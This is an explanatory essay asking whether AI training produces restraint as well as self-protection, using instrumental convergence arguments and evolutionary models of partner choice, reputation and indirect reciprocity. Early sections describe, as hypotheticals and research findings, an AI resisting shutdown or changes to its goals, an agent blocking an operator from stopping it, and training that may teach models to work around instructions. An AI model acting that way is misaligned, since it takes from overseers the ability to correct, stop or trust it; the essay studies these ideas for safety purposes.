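# Does AI training select for restraint as well as self-protection? What partner choice models from evolutionary biology suggest

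## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

Self-protection is behaviour that keeps a system running, unchanged or supplied with resources, whatever causes that behaviour. Restraint is forgoing a gain that one could take at another's expense. People show a good deal of both. Most lock their doors, and most don't take other people's unlocked bicycles. Evolutionary biologists explain part of that restraint by how others responded to cheating. People known as cheats lost partners, lost the help of third parties or were punished, so they often lost more than they gained by cheating.

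Companies, by contrast, make AI systems by training them, which means adjusting the billions of numbers (the weights) inside a network until its outputs score well on some measure. They then run many copies of the result, often alongside other AI systems. Since 2008 researchers have had a general argument for expecting such systems to protect themselves, and tests have since found behaviour that fits it. There is no equally general argument for expecting restraint. AI systems will show restraint only if something in their training or use produces it, and it is an open question whether anything does so in the way that partners, reputation and punishment did for people.

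### Staying in operation as a means to other goals

The standard example is a chess robot from *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk. The robot's only goal is to play and win chess, and Omohundro pointed out that it plays no more games once someone turns it off.

Suppose the chess robot wins six games a day and could run for another year, but its operator plans to switch it off tonight. If the robot does nothing, it wins no more games. If it gives up a day's play to jam the switch, it still has 364 days left, or 2,184 wins. A machine that picks whichever action leads to the most wins will jam the switch, even though survival is not part of its goal. The same would be true if its goal were brewing tea. Survival here is instrumental, meaning that the robot has reason to secure it as a means to some other goal and not for its own sake. Omohundro (2016), in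 *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, and that it made some of his lecture audiences furious.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the general claim its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides survival, he lists better reasoning, better technology, more resources and keeping one's final goals unchanged. He thinks that for software, keeping its final goals may matter more than survival. A chess program with ten running copies loses little if one is shut down, but it loses nearly everything if someone rewrites all ten to play draughts. Resisting changes to one's goals therefore counts as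 self-protection too.

All this holds only for a system that has a goal about the future, can foresee how shutdown would affect that goal, and can act in a way that affects the switch. Omohundro's talk was about "sufficiently powerful" systems that act in the world. *The Fantasies Around “Basic AI Drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, interprets him as describing the kind of AI that already existed. On that reading the claim fails, because an ordinary chess program can only choose chess moves, and no chess move affects the power supply. AI agents that can run commands on a computer come much closer to the systems Omohundro described than chess programs did.

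It is less clear how strong the pull is. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. A system might predict its own shutdown but have nothing that makes it resist. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, to ask what agents would tend to do if their basic desires were chosen at random. He found biases towards certain choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's present desires. These biases are in the direction Omohundro and Bostrom expected, but a bias is much weaker than a drive that nearly every agent has.

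### Why restraint needs a cause of its own

The chess robot could win more games by taking over a neighbour's computer and using it to analyse openings, and its goal counts only wins, not the neighbour's loss. Omohundro himself concluded that more resources help with almost any goal and that "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them. The same reasoning would lead to restraint only if the robot's goal gave some weight to the neighbour's loss, or if harming the neighbour also harmed the robot, as it would if the neighbour supplied its electricity.

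Bostrom saw that restraint can sometimes benefit the agent that shows it. An agent may miss out on good deals if possible partners cannot trust it to keep its side. This gives it a reason to keep its word, and perhaps even to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify that it has. This instrumental case for restraint is much narrower than the one for self-protection, because it needs partners who have something to offer and can see enough to know whom to trust. Bostrom also warns against relying on this incentive, because an agent that behaves well only as a means will stop as soon as it expects to gain more by behaving badly.

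Theorists study the simplest form of the problem with the donation game, in which one player can give another a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to themselves. In this example, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and two strangers choose once, at the same time, whether to give, and never meet again. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| | The other gives | The other does not give |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
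| **Does not give** | 3 | 0 |

A player is 1 unit better off not giving, whatever the other player does. Not giving earns 3 rather than 2 if the other player gives (left column), and 0 rather than −1 if the other player doesn't (right column). If both players follow this reasoning, they each get 0, but they would have gotten 2 each if both had given.

The same game can describe restraint as well as generosity. Suppose each player can grab 1 unit by making the other lose 3. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both grab, each gets −2. If only one grabs, the grabber gets 1 and the other gets −3. Each payoff is 2 lower than in the table, so grabbing still beats holding back by 1 unit.

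In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) find the same difficulty among AI lineages, which are families of systems that share weights or a training recipe and pass their behaviour on to later versions. A lineage that spends resources on helping people grows more slowly. If people prosper as a result and support AI more generously, every lineage may gain, including those that didn't help. Mutual benefit between people and AI is therefore not enough to explain why helping would spread, because some of the return has to go to the helpers in particular.

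### What natural selection requires

Selection alone can make giving die out, even if no one reasons about payoffs. Selection is the process by which some variants leave more copies or last longer than others because of what they do. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals vary, variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and these differences pass at least in part from parent to offspring.

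That list leaves out much of what people associate with evolution. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so genes are optional. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will change in proportion if one divides faster. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, after three hours each original cell has 512 descendants in the fast strain and 64 in the slow one, so a population that began evenly split is now 89 per cent fast strain.

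Even with all three conditions in place, a population can stand still. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, imagines taller individuals who have slightly more offspring than short ones, but offspring slightly shorter than themselves. The two effects can cancel. Where offspring copy their parents exactly, prediction is easier, and the chapter gives a formula for it. If a share *p* of the population is of type A, and the two types leave on average *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> offspring, the share of A in the next generation is

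*p*′ = *pW*<sub>A</sub> / (*pW*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*)*W*<sub>B</sub>).

The donation game fits directly into it. Suppose that everyone has five offspring before any giving, that payoffs add to or subtract from that number, and that nine in ten individuals are givers who meet partners at random. A giver receives 3 units nine times in ten and always loses 1, so it averages 6.7 offspring. A non-giver receives the same and loses nothing, so it averages 7.7. After one generation, givers have fallen from 90 per cent of the population to 88.7, and their share keeps falling until hardly any are left. By then the average individual has 5 offspring, down from 6.8 at the start. This result depends heavily on partners meeting at random. Partner choice (picking, keeping or leaving partners according to how they behave) matters to biologists because it breaks that assumption.

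AI development appears to meet Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it meets each one: there are many different systems, developers adapt old versions into new ones or at least reuse their designs and training data, and some systems spread much further than others. Inheritance may even work better in AI than in animals. A dog does not pass on the tricks it has learned, but evolving AI could pass on acquired traits, as Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research noted when announcing a study of the subject.

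*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich also grant that AI satisfies the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that a process can do so and still be very unlike evolution in the wild. In July 2026, when Müller and his co-authors published *Reply to Boudry*, researchers still disagreed about how close AI had come to ecosystem scenarios.

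None of this determines which traits win. Lewontin's conditions don't specify why one variant outdoes another, and selection produced both wolves and lapdogs. Hendrycks himself lists usefulness to the user among the traits that could help an AI system spread.

### What the stages of training do

Selection means choosing among versions of a system, whereas training changes the internals of a single version. Language models, the text-producing networks that most current AI agents run on, are trained in several stages.

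During pretraining, the network goes through an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After every batch, the network is adjusted to make the words that actually came next a little more probable. The finished model can continue almost any text in the manner of whoever might have written it. A thought experiment from the discussion under Steven Byrnes's post *Why We Should Expect Ruthless Sociopath ASI* shows how much this depends on the habits of real writers. If people throughout the training text always lied right after announcing that they would be honest, training a model to follow a promise of honesty would make it lie.

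Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of text. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) reports a suggestion from the research group Palisade that, because scores in mathematics and coding often depend mainly on the final answer, training may encourage a model to work around obstacles, including some of its instructions.

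Training on human preferences is used for qualities that no automatic checker can score, such as tact. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices and scores answers accordingly. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the pretrained model. Raters can favour an answer that spares someone else a loss, but only if they can tell from the answer that it did so.

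### Three ways to the same behaviour

An AI agent might block an operator's attempt to stop it halfway through a job for several reasons. Users may have kept the versions that finished their jobs and dropped the ones that stopped easily, which would select directly for stubbornness. The agent may have learned in reinforcement learning that an unfinished job scores zero, so it stays on to get the score. Or it may be continuing a familiar story, since people have written many in which a machine resists being shut down.

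Restraint can arise in the same ways. Suppose an agent shares a computer with others and leaves them processing time that it could have taken. Its developers may have discarded earlier versions that took more. The agent may have learned to avoid complaints because they lower its score. Or it may be imitating considerate colleagues in the text it was trained on.

Someone who watches only the behaviour cannot tell these causes apart, but they lead to different predictions. Restraint that is only a means to an end should disappear once nobody can trace who used up the machine's resources. Restraint that developers selected for directly could survive that change for a while, until enough new versions had been trained and replaced under the new conditions. Restraint copied from human writing should be most dependable in situations like those people write about, and few authors have described thousands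 of copies of one program competing for the same processors. In practice the causes mix, because reinforcement learning builds on whatever the model learned in pretraining.

There are four views on what to expect. Hendrycks holds that competition will spread AI systems that protect themselves and show no restraint toward people. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to animal domestication, in which breeders can select for docility as long as they control reproduction. Lo and Zhao hold that the outcome depends on how accurately people direct their help to the AI systems that benefited them, and on how much those systems still need that help. Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, strongly emphasizes what he calls Approval Reward, a proposed reward in the human brain that responds to what others think of us, or would think if they knew.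 The fourth view, which builds on this idea, is that AI will show lasting restraint only if it learns restraint from people or its designers build restraint into the reward.

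## How being able to choose partners makes restraint pay

Giving died out in the donation game because partners met at random. When individuals can refuse or leave a partner, givers can end up mostly with other givers, and non-givers with each other or alone. Biologists have worked out in some detail when this sorting happens and how complete it is.

### Two birds and one nest

In a biological market, organisms trade goods or services and can compare partners, so supply and demand set the terms. The term comes from Noë and Hammerstein's *Biological markets* (1994) and their shorter article of the same name (1995). They explained the idea with two imaginary animals. A snake builds a nest in the open desert and guards it against predators. A bird lays her own eggs in the nest and shades it with her tail. A longer tail protects the snake's eggs better but takes more of the bird's resources to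 grow.

Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird, and six with a long-tailed one. A bird with a place in the nest can lay six eggs, but growing a short tail sets her back the equivalent of one egg, and a long tail three. If only one bird seeks a place, the snake does best to accept her even if her tail is short, because four surviving eggs are better than two. The bird therefore grows a short tail and ends up with the equivalent of five eggs instead of three.

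Now suppose two birds apply for the same place. Each grows her tail before the snake decides, and the snake chooses the bird with the longer tail, or picks at random if the tails are the same length. The table shows one bird's average payoff.

| | Rival's tail is short | Rival's tail is long |
|---|---|---|
| **Own tail is short** | 6/2 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **Own tail is long** | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6/2 − 3 = 0 |

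A bird gets 1 more with a long tail than with a short one, whatever its rival does. The four payoffs are the same as in the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, where a short tail corresponds to giving. Each bird would get 2 if both kept their tails short, but competition leaves each with 0, and the snake gets good service because the birds supplying her fail to cooperate with each other.

In this model, the value of the service varies, and the snake chooses its partner. A rejected bird loses her chance to breed and whatever she put into growing her tail.

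The effect of partner choice also depends on how easily choosers can compare offers. Noë and Hammerstein modelled large populations in which choosers look for suppliers who can make a high or a low effort. If choosers can easily compare several offers, low effort stops being stable once suppliers outnumber choosers by enough. If choosers meet suppliers one at a time and each further search is difficult, choosers may keep accepting any offer and suppliers may keep making little effort, even when suppliers are plentiful.

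Noë and Hammerstein considered only goods that a trader cannot take by force, so their model explains why a supplier would offer more, but not why a strong party would refrain from robbing a weak one. Animals do sometimes turn on their partners. Some ants protect sap-sucking insects from predators and feed on the sugary liquid they excrete. In a 1954 study that Noë and Hammerstein describe, M. J. Way gave such ants a better source of sugar, and the ants began to eat the insects they had been tending.

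### Choosiness and cooperation can rise together

The snake could compare two birds without losing anything. In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008) studied what happens when switching partners reduces an individual's payoff. They simulated a large population that plays in pairs over repeated rounds. Each individual inherits two traits that stay fixed for life: how much effort it makes, and the least effort it will accept from a partner. If its partner falls short, it leaves to find another, and the search reduces its payoff. The partner it leaves must also search, so an individual whose partners keep leaving has its payoff reduced each time.

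McNamara gives two conditions for leaving a partner to be worthwhile in *Why it pays to be choosy* (2008), the University of Bristol's account of the study. There must be better partners to find and enough time left to benefit from a new one, which is more likely in long-lived animals. Where both conditions hold, individuals who make little effort lose partners and the average effort rises. Choosy individuals can then hold out for partners who make more effort, and cooperation can grow even in a population that starts without it.

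The first condition is hard to maintain because successful partner choice tends to remove it. If everyone makes the same effort, a choosy individual spends time searching but finds no better partner. Choosiness is then no longer an advantage, and as choosy individuals become rarer, others can again make little effort without losing partners. McNamara and colleagues found that the level of cooperation depends critically on how much behavioural variation mutation and similar processes keep supplying.

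Gilbert Roberts's simulations in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015) also suggest that choosiness can be effective without spreading to the whole population. Individuals could see a score of each other's past giving. About half the population used this score to choose partners, and cooperation averaged 88 per cent.

### What happens to a cheat who moves on

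A simplified example shows what a cheat stands to lose. As an illustration, take the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and let either partner leave after any round. A cooperator in a lasting pair earns *b* − *c* = 2 per round. A cheat takes 3 from a cooperator, loses that partner and has to find another. If a share *x* of available partners are cooperators and finding a new partner costs *k*, the cheat averages *xb* − *k* per round. Cheating therefore pays when

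*xb* − *k* > *b* − *c*.

With *x* = 0.9, the cheat averages 2.7 − *k*, which is more than 2 if *k* is below 0.7. With *x* = 0.5, it averages 1.5 at best, so cheating fails even if finding a partner doesn't reduce its payoff.

The share *x* is the proportion of cooperators among those looking for a partner, which can be much lower than their proportion in the whole population. Suppose nine in ten individuals cooperate, pairs of cooperators last ten rounds on average, and any pair with a cheat splits up after one round. Before each round, most cooperators already have a partner but every cheat is looking for one, so only 59 per cent of those looking are cooperators. With free search, a cheat averages 1.77 per round and a cooperator 1.80, including the rounds cooperators lose to cheats.

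If only one individual in a hundred is a cheat, 91 per cent of those looking for a partner are cooperators, and the cheat averages 2.74. So when moving on carries no penalty, rare cheats spread until they make up about 9 per cent of the population. Being able to leave keeps them at that level, but they disappear only if moving on carries a penalty.

In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) studied a much fuller version of this problem, in which nobody knows a new partner's past and almost any strategy can evolve. Theorists had already shown that a population cannot be stable if everyone cooperates from the first round, because a cheat can take the first gift, leave and do the same to the next partner. The stable cooperative strategies begin each partnership with one or more rounds of not giving. A cheat who keeps switching partners has to wait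 through those rounds every time, so the waiting has the same effect as *k*.

Despite the loss from those unproductive opening rounds, Graser and colleagues found that cooperation was on average 42 per cent higher in simulations where partners could leave than in simulations where they could not. They averaged over a wide range of benefits and partnership lengths, and the exact figure depends on the range they chose. Cooperation was higher partly because cheats came to meet mostly other cheats.

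### Outside options set the terms

An outside option is what a party can get if it leaves its current partner. A party that can leave doesn't have to accept less than that, so outside options limit how badly one partner can treat another.

Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard used partner choice in 2011 to explain why two partners of unequal power might split a gain equally. Suppose each pair has 10 units to divide, and chance decides which member is dominant and proposes the split. An individual who walks away has an even chance of being dominant next time, so it can expect an average of 5 units from its next encounter, whatever the usual split is. If finding that encounter takes almost no time or effort, nobody needs to accept less than 5 now, and the dominant member has to offer half.

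The argument works because a partner who is dominant now may be subordinate later. Debove, André and Baumard examined this in *Partner Choice Creates Fairness in Humans* (2015), using an experiment, simulations and a mathematical model. In all three, partner choice led to fair divisions only when the partners had equal outside options. In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Baumard, André and Sperber had already based a theory of human fairness on partner choice. If they are right, people came to care about fairness when most of them could find someone else to work with.

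According to *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017), how choosy individuals should be depends on how fast they meet new partners and how fast existing pairs split up. Someone who can find a partner in a day and keep that partner for a hundred days should be choosy, while someone who needs a hundred days to find a partner for a single day should accept almost anyone.

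A good outside option protects the party that has it, but also leaves that party freer to treat others badly. For example, a partnership might have ten rounds left and be worth 2 units per round to each side. One partner gets a single chance to take 8 units from the other, but doing so would end the partnership. If that partner would earn nothing elsewhere, taking the 8 units would lose it 20, so it holds back. If it could earn 1.5 per round elsewhere, it would lose only 5, so it takes them. A partner that would do just as well alone would lose nothing. Way's ants were close to that position once they had a better source of sugar.

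### Evidence from reefs, nests and roots

The best-known test comes from cleaner fish, which live on coral reefs and eat parasites and dead skin off larger fish, called clients. Cleaners sometimes take a bite of the client too. Some clients can swim to another cleaner, while others can reach only one. According to Hammerstein and Noë's *Biological trade and markets* (2016), Redouan Bshary found that clients that could reach only one cleaner got worse service.

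Clients that travel also differ from clients that stay in other ways, so the observation alone doesn't prove that choice is the cause. In *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force in the payoff distribution* (2002), Bshary and Alexandra Grutter replaced the clients with plates carrying equal amounts of food. They left one kind of plate in place and removed the other kind if the cleaner ignored it, as if a client had swum off. The cleaners soon learned to go first to the plates that would otherwise be removed.

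A later experiment by the same two researchers tested something closer to restraint than serving someone first. Cleaners learned to eat food they liked less when eating their preferred food made the plate disappear. The threat of leaving works only if the cleaner loses something when a client leaves. A cleaner with other clients waiting could bite one and move straight on to the next.

Researchers also changed the market itself in a field experiment on wild vervet monkeys, which Hammerstein and Noë describe. One low-ranking female was at first the only monkey who could provide her group with food from the experimenters, and the others groomed her more in return. When the experimenters gave a second female the same ability, the others had an alternative and groomed the first much less, even though she was as useful as before.

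In paper wasps, subordinate females help a dominant breeder in return for a place in her group. When researchers gave subordinates more nesting spots and potential partners to choose from nearby, the subordinates foraged less for their groups, and the dominants apparently had to accept it. One of the researchers explains this result in *What trade deals can teach us about the animal kingdom*, published in The Conversation.

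Even organisms without brains can choose partners. Soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in small swellings on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant gives them food and oxygen. Toby Kiers and colleagues (2003) replaced the air around some roots with a mixture that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria there had almost none to deliver. These bacteria reproduced only about half as well as the ones that could deliver nitrogen. All the bacteria came from the same strain, which suggests that the plant's response caused the difference, rather than a weakness in the bacteria.

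It is less clear whether such sanctions keep cheats rare. A US research project, reported on the grants database Grantome, ran a greenhouse experiment in which selection favoured strains of rhizobia that gave their hosts less. Yet highly cooperative strains dominated the natural population the bacteria came from. The researchers explain this by saying that wild legumes have access to many strains and can avoid rewarding the worse ones. But in a model from the same project, if the bacteria have any control over the exchange, cheating strains may spread even when plants avoid helping them.

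In all these cases the benefit goes to the party that chooses. Female scorpionflies judge a mate by the dead insect he brings as a gift. When many males offer prey, females turn down small gifts, and when few do, they accept anything. Noë and Hammerstein treat this as a market in which female choice favours males that bring larger prey. This preference gives males no reason to spare the insects they catch.

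### Generosity for show

People vary in how generously they are seen to treat others, and onlookers can use this to choose partners. *Competitive altruism* (Roberts, 1998) proposed that individuals compete to be more generous than their rivals because the most generous get the best partners. An individual who gives less than its rivals is left with worse partners or none. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that the chooser doesn't have to repay the generosity, because a place in a profitable partnership can be enough of a reward.

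People do seem to compete in this way. *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay and Willer, 2007) reports experiments in which participants gave more when an onlooker could choose one of them as a partner than when the onlooker could only watch. Barclay stresses in *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans* (2013) that people judge generosity by comparing rivals, so no fixed amount is enough.

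The obvious worry is that onlookers can reward only what they see. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, shows that the problem goes further: partner choice can make unseen behaviour worse. In his model, two individuals have a good partnership, and one of them is at risk of dying or becoming unable to continue. The other can pay a cost *a* to raise the chance that the partnership survives by Δ*w*. Nobody will know about this help, so the only reason to give it is to keep a useful partner. If the partner is lost, a third party can take its place with probability *f*. Unseen help pays when

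(1 − *f*) × Δ*w* × (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *a*,

where *w* is the chance that the partnership continues without help, and (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is what a continuing partnership is worth.

For example, let *b* − *c* = 2 and *w* = 0.8, so that a partnership is worth 10, and suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the chance of the partnership continuing from 0.8 to 0.95. Unseen help then adds 1.5 to the helper's expected future payoff if the partner is irreplaceable, which makes it worthwhile, but only 0.75 if there is an even chance of finding a replacement, which does not. The chance of a replacement makes visible help more valuable, however. If others treat a failure to help as cheating, someone who helps can expect 9.5 from future partnerships when no replacement is available and 9.75 when there is an even chance of finding one, while someone who doesn't help gets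 nothing in either case.

Experiments support the first half of this. In one that Barclay describes, he and Pleasant let people pay anonymously to keep a cooperative partner in a game. People were less willing to pay when a good replacement was available.

Costly signalling theory partly answers the worry about display. A signal can be reliable if sending it benefits only those who have the quality it advertises. According to Hammerstein and Noë, whoever sends the stronger signal must lose less by producing the extra amount than a weaker signaller would, counting the opportunities each gives up. Roberts suggested that generous acts make especially good signals because the receivers benefit from them directly.

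Suppose newcomers can make a public gift of 5, and onlookers accept as partners only those who do. A trustworthy newcomer expects to earn 2 a round for ten rounds, or 20 in total, so the gift is worth making. A cheat earns 3 a round, so the gift is not worth making if its partner leaves after one round. But if the cheat can go undetected for four rounds, it collects 12, and onlookers can no longer use the gift to tell the two apart. A public sacrifice like this is therefore good evidence of later behaviour only where partners soon find out about cheating.

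Choosers don't have to rely on displays alone. Barclay suggests that they can look for help that was discovered by accident, for commitments that would make partners worse off if they left, and perhaps for how well someone's previous partners have fared. They can also choose partners who are visibly unable to cheat, which serves them as well as good intentions would. In the lazuli bunting, a songbird, older males let young males settle next to them and then father some of the chicks that the young males raise. They admit only the drabbest young males, which pose little competition because the older males' own mates would almost certainly reject them. Hammerstein and Noë think that this has favoured young males that stay drab for longer.

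Some harms persist under every form of partner choice. Male fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*), for example, transfer sperm along with a toxic protein that shortens the female's life. Hammerstein and Noë observe that females could select for less toxic males only if they could test for the toxin before mating.

### Conditions for partner choice to produce restraint

Partner choice favours restraint to the extent that these conditions hold:

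1. Potential partners differ in how they behave, and each behaves much the same from one partnership to the next.
2. Choosers can compare partners cheaply and soon find out about cheating, including cheating that they do not see directly.
3. Better partners are available, and choosers can leave a bad one at little cost.
4. Cheats lose by moving on, because search is expensive, because new partners give nothing at first, or because most of those still looking for partners are cheats too.
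5. Partnerships last long enough to repay the cost of searching and of holding back.
6. Each side needs something from the other that it cannot take by force or get as easily elsewhere.
7. Rivals for the same partner compete and do not agree among themselves to offer less.
8. Whoever would suffer from a lack of restraint is doing the choosing, or matters to those who are.
9. Losing partners either reduces the number of offspring or copies that inherit the cheat's behaviour, or teaches the cheat to behave differently.

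## How reputation and punishment make restraint pay

A cheat who can easily find new partners loses little when an old one leaves. Other people can still make cheating less worthwhile by withholding help from anyone known to have cheated, or by harming the cheat directly at some loss to themselves. Both take effort, and ignoring the cheating is often easier.

### Help from people who have only heard of you

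In indirect reciprocity, third parties help an individual because it is known to have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 100 individuals who meet in random pairs, so rarely that hardly any meet the same partner twice. One member of each pair can help the other, as in the donation game. Helping raises the donor's public score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. Each individual inherits a threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high.

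In one run, individuals averaged only 2.5 encounters per generation. After 166 generations, the only threshold left was a score of zero, so everyone helped newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

Real donors often know nothing about the person in front of them. Nowak and Sigmund therefore also studied a simpler version in which a donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability *q* and otherwise assumes that it is good. Suppose that nearly everyone helps people with a good name and refuses people with a bad one, and compare what two individuals get from one turn as donor and one as recipient. A helper pays *c* and receives *b*. A cheat pays nothing, but receives *b* only from donors who don't know its reputation, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Helping therefore pays better if

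*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, helpers do better than cheats only if donors know the recipient's reputation more than a third of the time. If donors know it half the time (*q* = 0.5), the helper gets 2 and the cheat gets 1.5. If they know it a quarter of the time (*q* = 0.25), the helper still gets 2, but the cheat gets 2.25.

The inequality ignores the time it takes for a cheat, who starts with a good reputation, to lose it. Nowak and Sigmund found that the average number of rounds must also exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). In the example, that means more than 2 rounds if everyone's reputation is known, 5 if *q* = 0.5 and 11 if *q* = 0.4. Cooperation also becomes rarer in larger groups. When about ten bystanders saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50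 and 18 per cent in groups of 100.

The same arithmetic applies to the grabbing version of the donation game if people rob those with a bad reputation and no one else. Whoever grabs gains 1 and then loses 3 with probability *q*, so holding back is the better choice if *q* is above a third. In this version, a bad reputation works like outlawry, which took away a person's legal protection and left others free to attack them.

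A corresponding condition applies when agents learn their behaviour instead of inheriting it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived γ*q* > *c*/*b* for software agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Here γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round's reward relative to the present one. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, γ must exceed two thirds. However, the agents in this test always refused recipients with a bad reputation and only had to learn how to treat the others, whereas refusing bad recipients is the hard part in Nowak and Sigmund's scheme.

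### Why refusing a cheat can ruin a good name

Under image scoring, as Nowak and Sigmund called their rule, a donor loses as much reputation by refusing a known cheat as by refusing someone with a good reputation. If *q* is 0.5, as before, refusing the cheat saves the donor 1 unit now but loses an expected 1.5 at the donor's next turn as recipient, so the donor does better to help. If *q* is only 0.25, the expected loss is 0.75, and the donor does better to refuse everybody. Because the recipient's reputation doesn't affect this comparison, the donor does best either to help everyone or to help no one. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) uses this argument to show that helping only recipients with good reputations is never stable under image scoring.

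Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein had raised the problem in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocation* (2001). They pointed out that individuals benefit from having a good score but gain nothing by considering the scores of others. In Nowak and Sigmund's own simulations, individuals who helped everyone therefore did as well as those who refused to help cheats, so the number of indiscriminate helpers could grow by chance. Once these helpers were common, cheats could exploit them, and the population went through endless cycles of cooperation and cheating.

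One way to fix image scoring is a rule called standing, under which people lose their good name only by refusing to help someone who has a good name. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that standing, unlike image scoring, can keep cooperation stable even when individuals sometimes make errors.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for such rules systematically. An observer who considers the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and whether the donor helped can face eight situations. Judging the donor good or bad in each gives 256 ways of judging. A donor faces four situations (good or bad donor, good or bad recipient), and choosing whether to help in each gives 16 ways of acting. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight stood out for keeping cooperation high and resisting cheats. *The leading eight* (2006) analysed them further. The table shows how observers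 judge a donor under these rules.

| What the donor did | Donor had a good name | Donor had a bad name |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone good | Good | Good |
| Refused someone good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused someone bad | Good | Rules differ |
| Helped someone bad | Rules differ | Rules differ |

All eight rules share five judgements. Each of the other three can go either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Under these rules, a donor in good standing who refuses to help a cheat saves 1 unit and stays in good standing, so the conflict in image scoring disappears. Someone who has lost their good standing can regain it by helping a person in good standing.

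These rules can maintain cooperation but do not guarantee that it starts. If nobody else helps, a lone helper gives something up and gets nothing back. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that universal cheating was stable under all 256 ways of judging they examined in their 2015 model.

### When people disagree about who is good

An observer can recognise a refusal as justified only if they agree with the donor about the recipient. Ohtsuki and Iwasa ensured this agreement by assuming that reputations were public. Suppose instead that people form their own opinions. Ana wrongly believes that Carl is a cheat, so she refuses to help him. Ben knows Carl is honest, so he thinks worse of Ana and refuses to help her. Anyone who still thinks well of Ana now thinks worse of Ben. Ana's mistake about Carl has damaged both her reputation and Ben's, although none of the three has cheated.

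Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight rules under these conditions. Five produced little cooperation. The other three could persist, but cooperation typically stayed below 70 per cent.

Whether forgiveness helps depends on how people forgive. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) examined observers who occasionally called someone good when that person was bad under their rule. This random leniency reduced cooperation, because every pardon that others did not share created a new disagreement.

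Leniency works better when it is based on more evidence. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) models observers who look at several of a person's acts before judging. Under the simplest successful rule, "look twice, forgive once", observers assign a good reputation to anyone who behaved well in at least one of two observed acts.

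Suppose that an honest person's acts look good 80 per cent of the time, because of errors and misunderstandings, and a cheat's look good 5 per cent of the time. An observer who looks once approves of 80 per cent of honest people and 5 per cent of cheats. An observer who looks twice and forgives one bad-looking act approves of 96 per cent of honest people and still just under 10 per cent of cheats. An observer who looks twice and forgives none approves of only 64 per cent of honest people. Michel-Mata and colleagues also found that more information without tolerance makes things worse.

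In their model, with a benefit five times the cost and 2 per cent error rates, more than 99 per cent of interactions were cooperative once "look twice, forgive once" had become established. The strategy worked both under image scoring and under rules that take the recipient's reputation into account. Under one such rule, stern judging, a few forgiving observers could not spread in a population made up mostly of cheats, so they had to be more numerous from the start. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues had already reported in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) that observers who keep running scores can also sustain cooperation despite private errors. So the 2018 results are a serious problem for observers who judge people by a single act, but less so for those who remember more.

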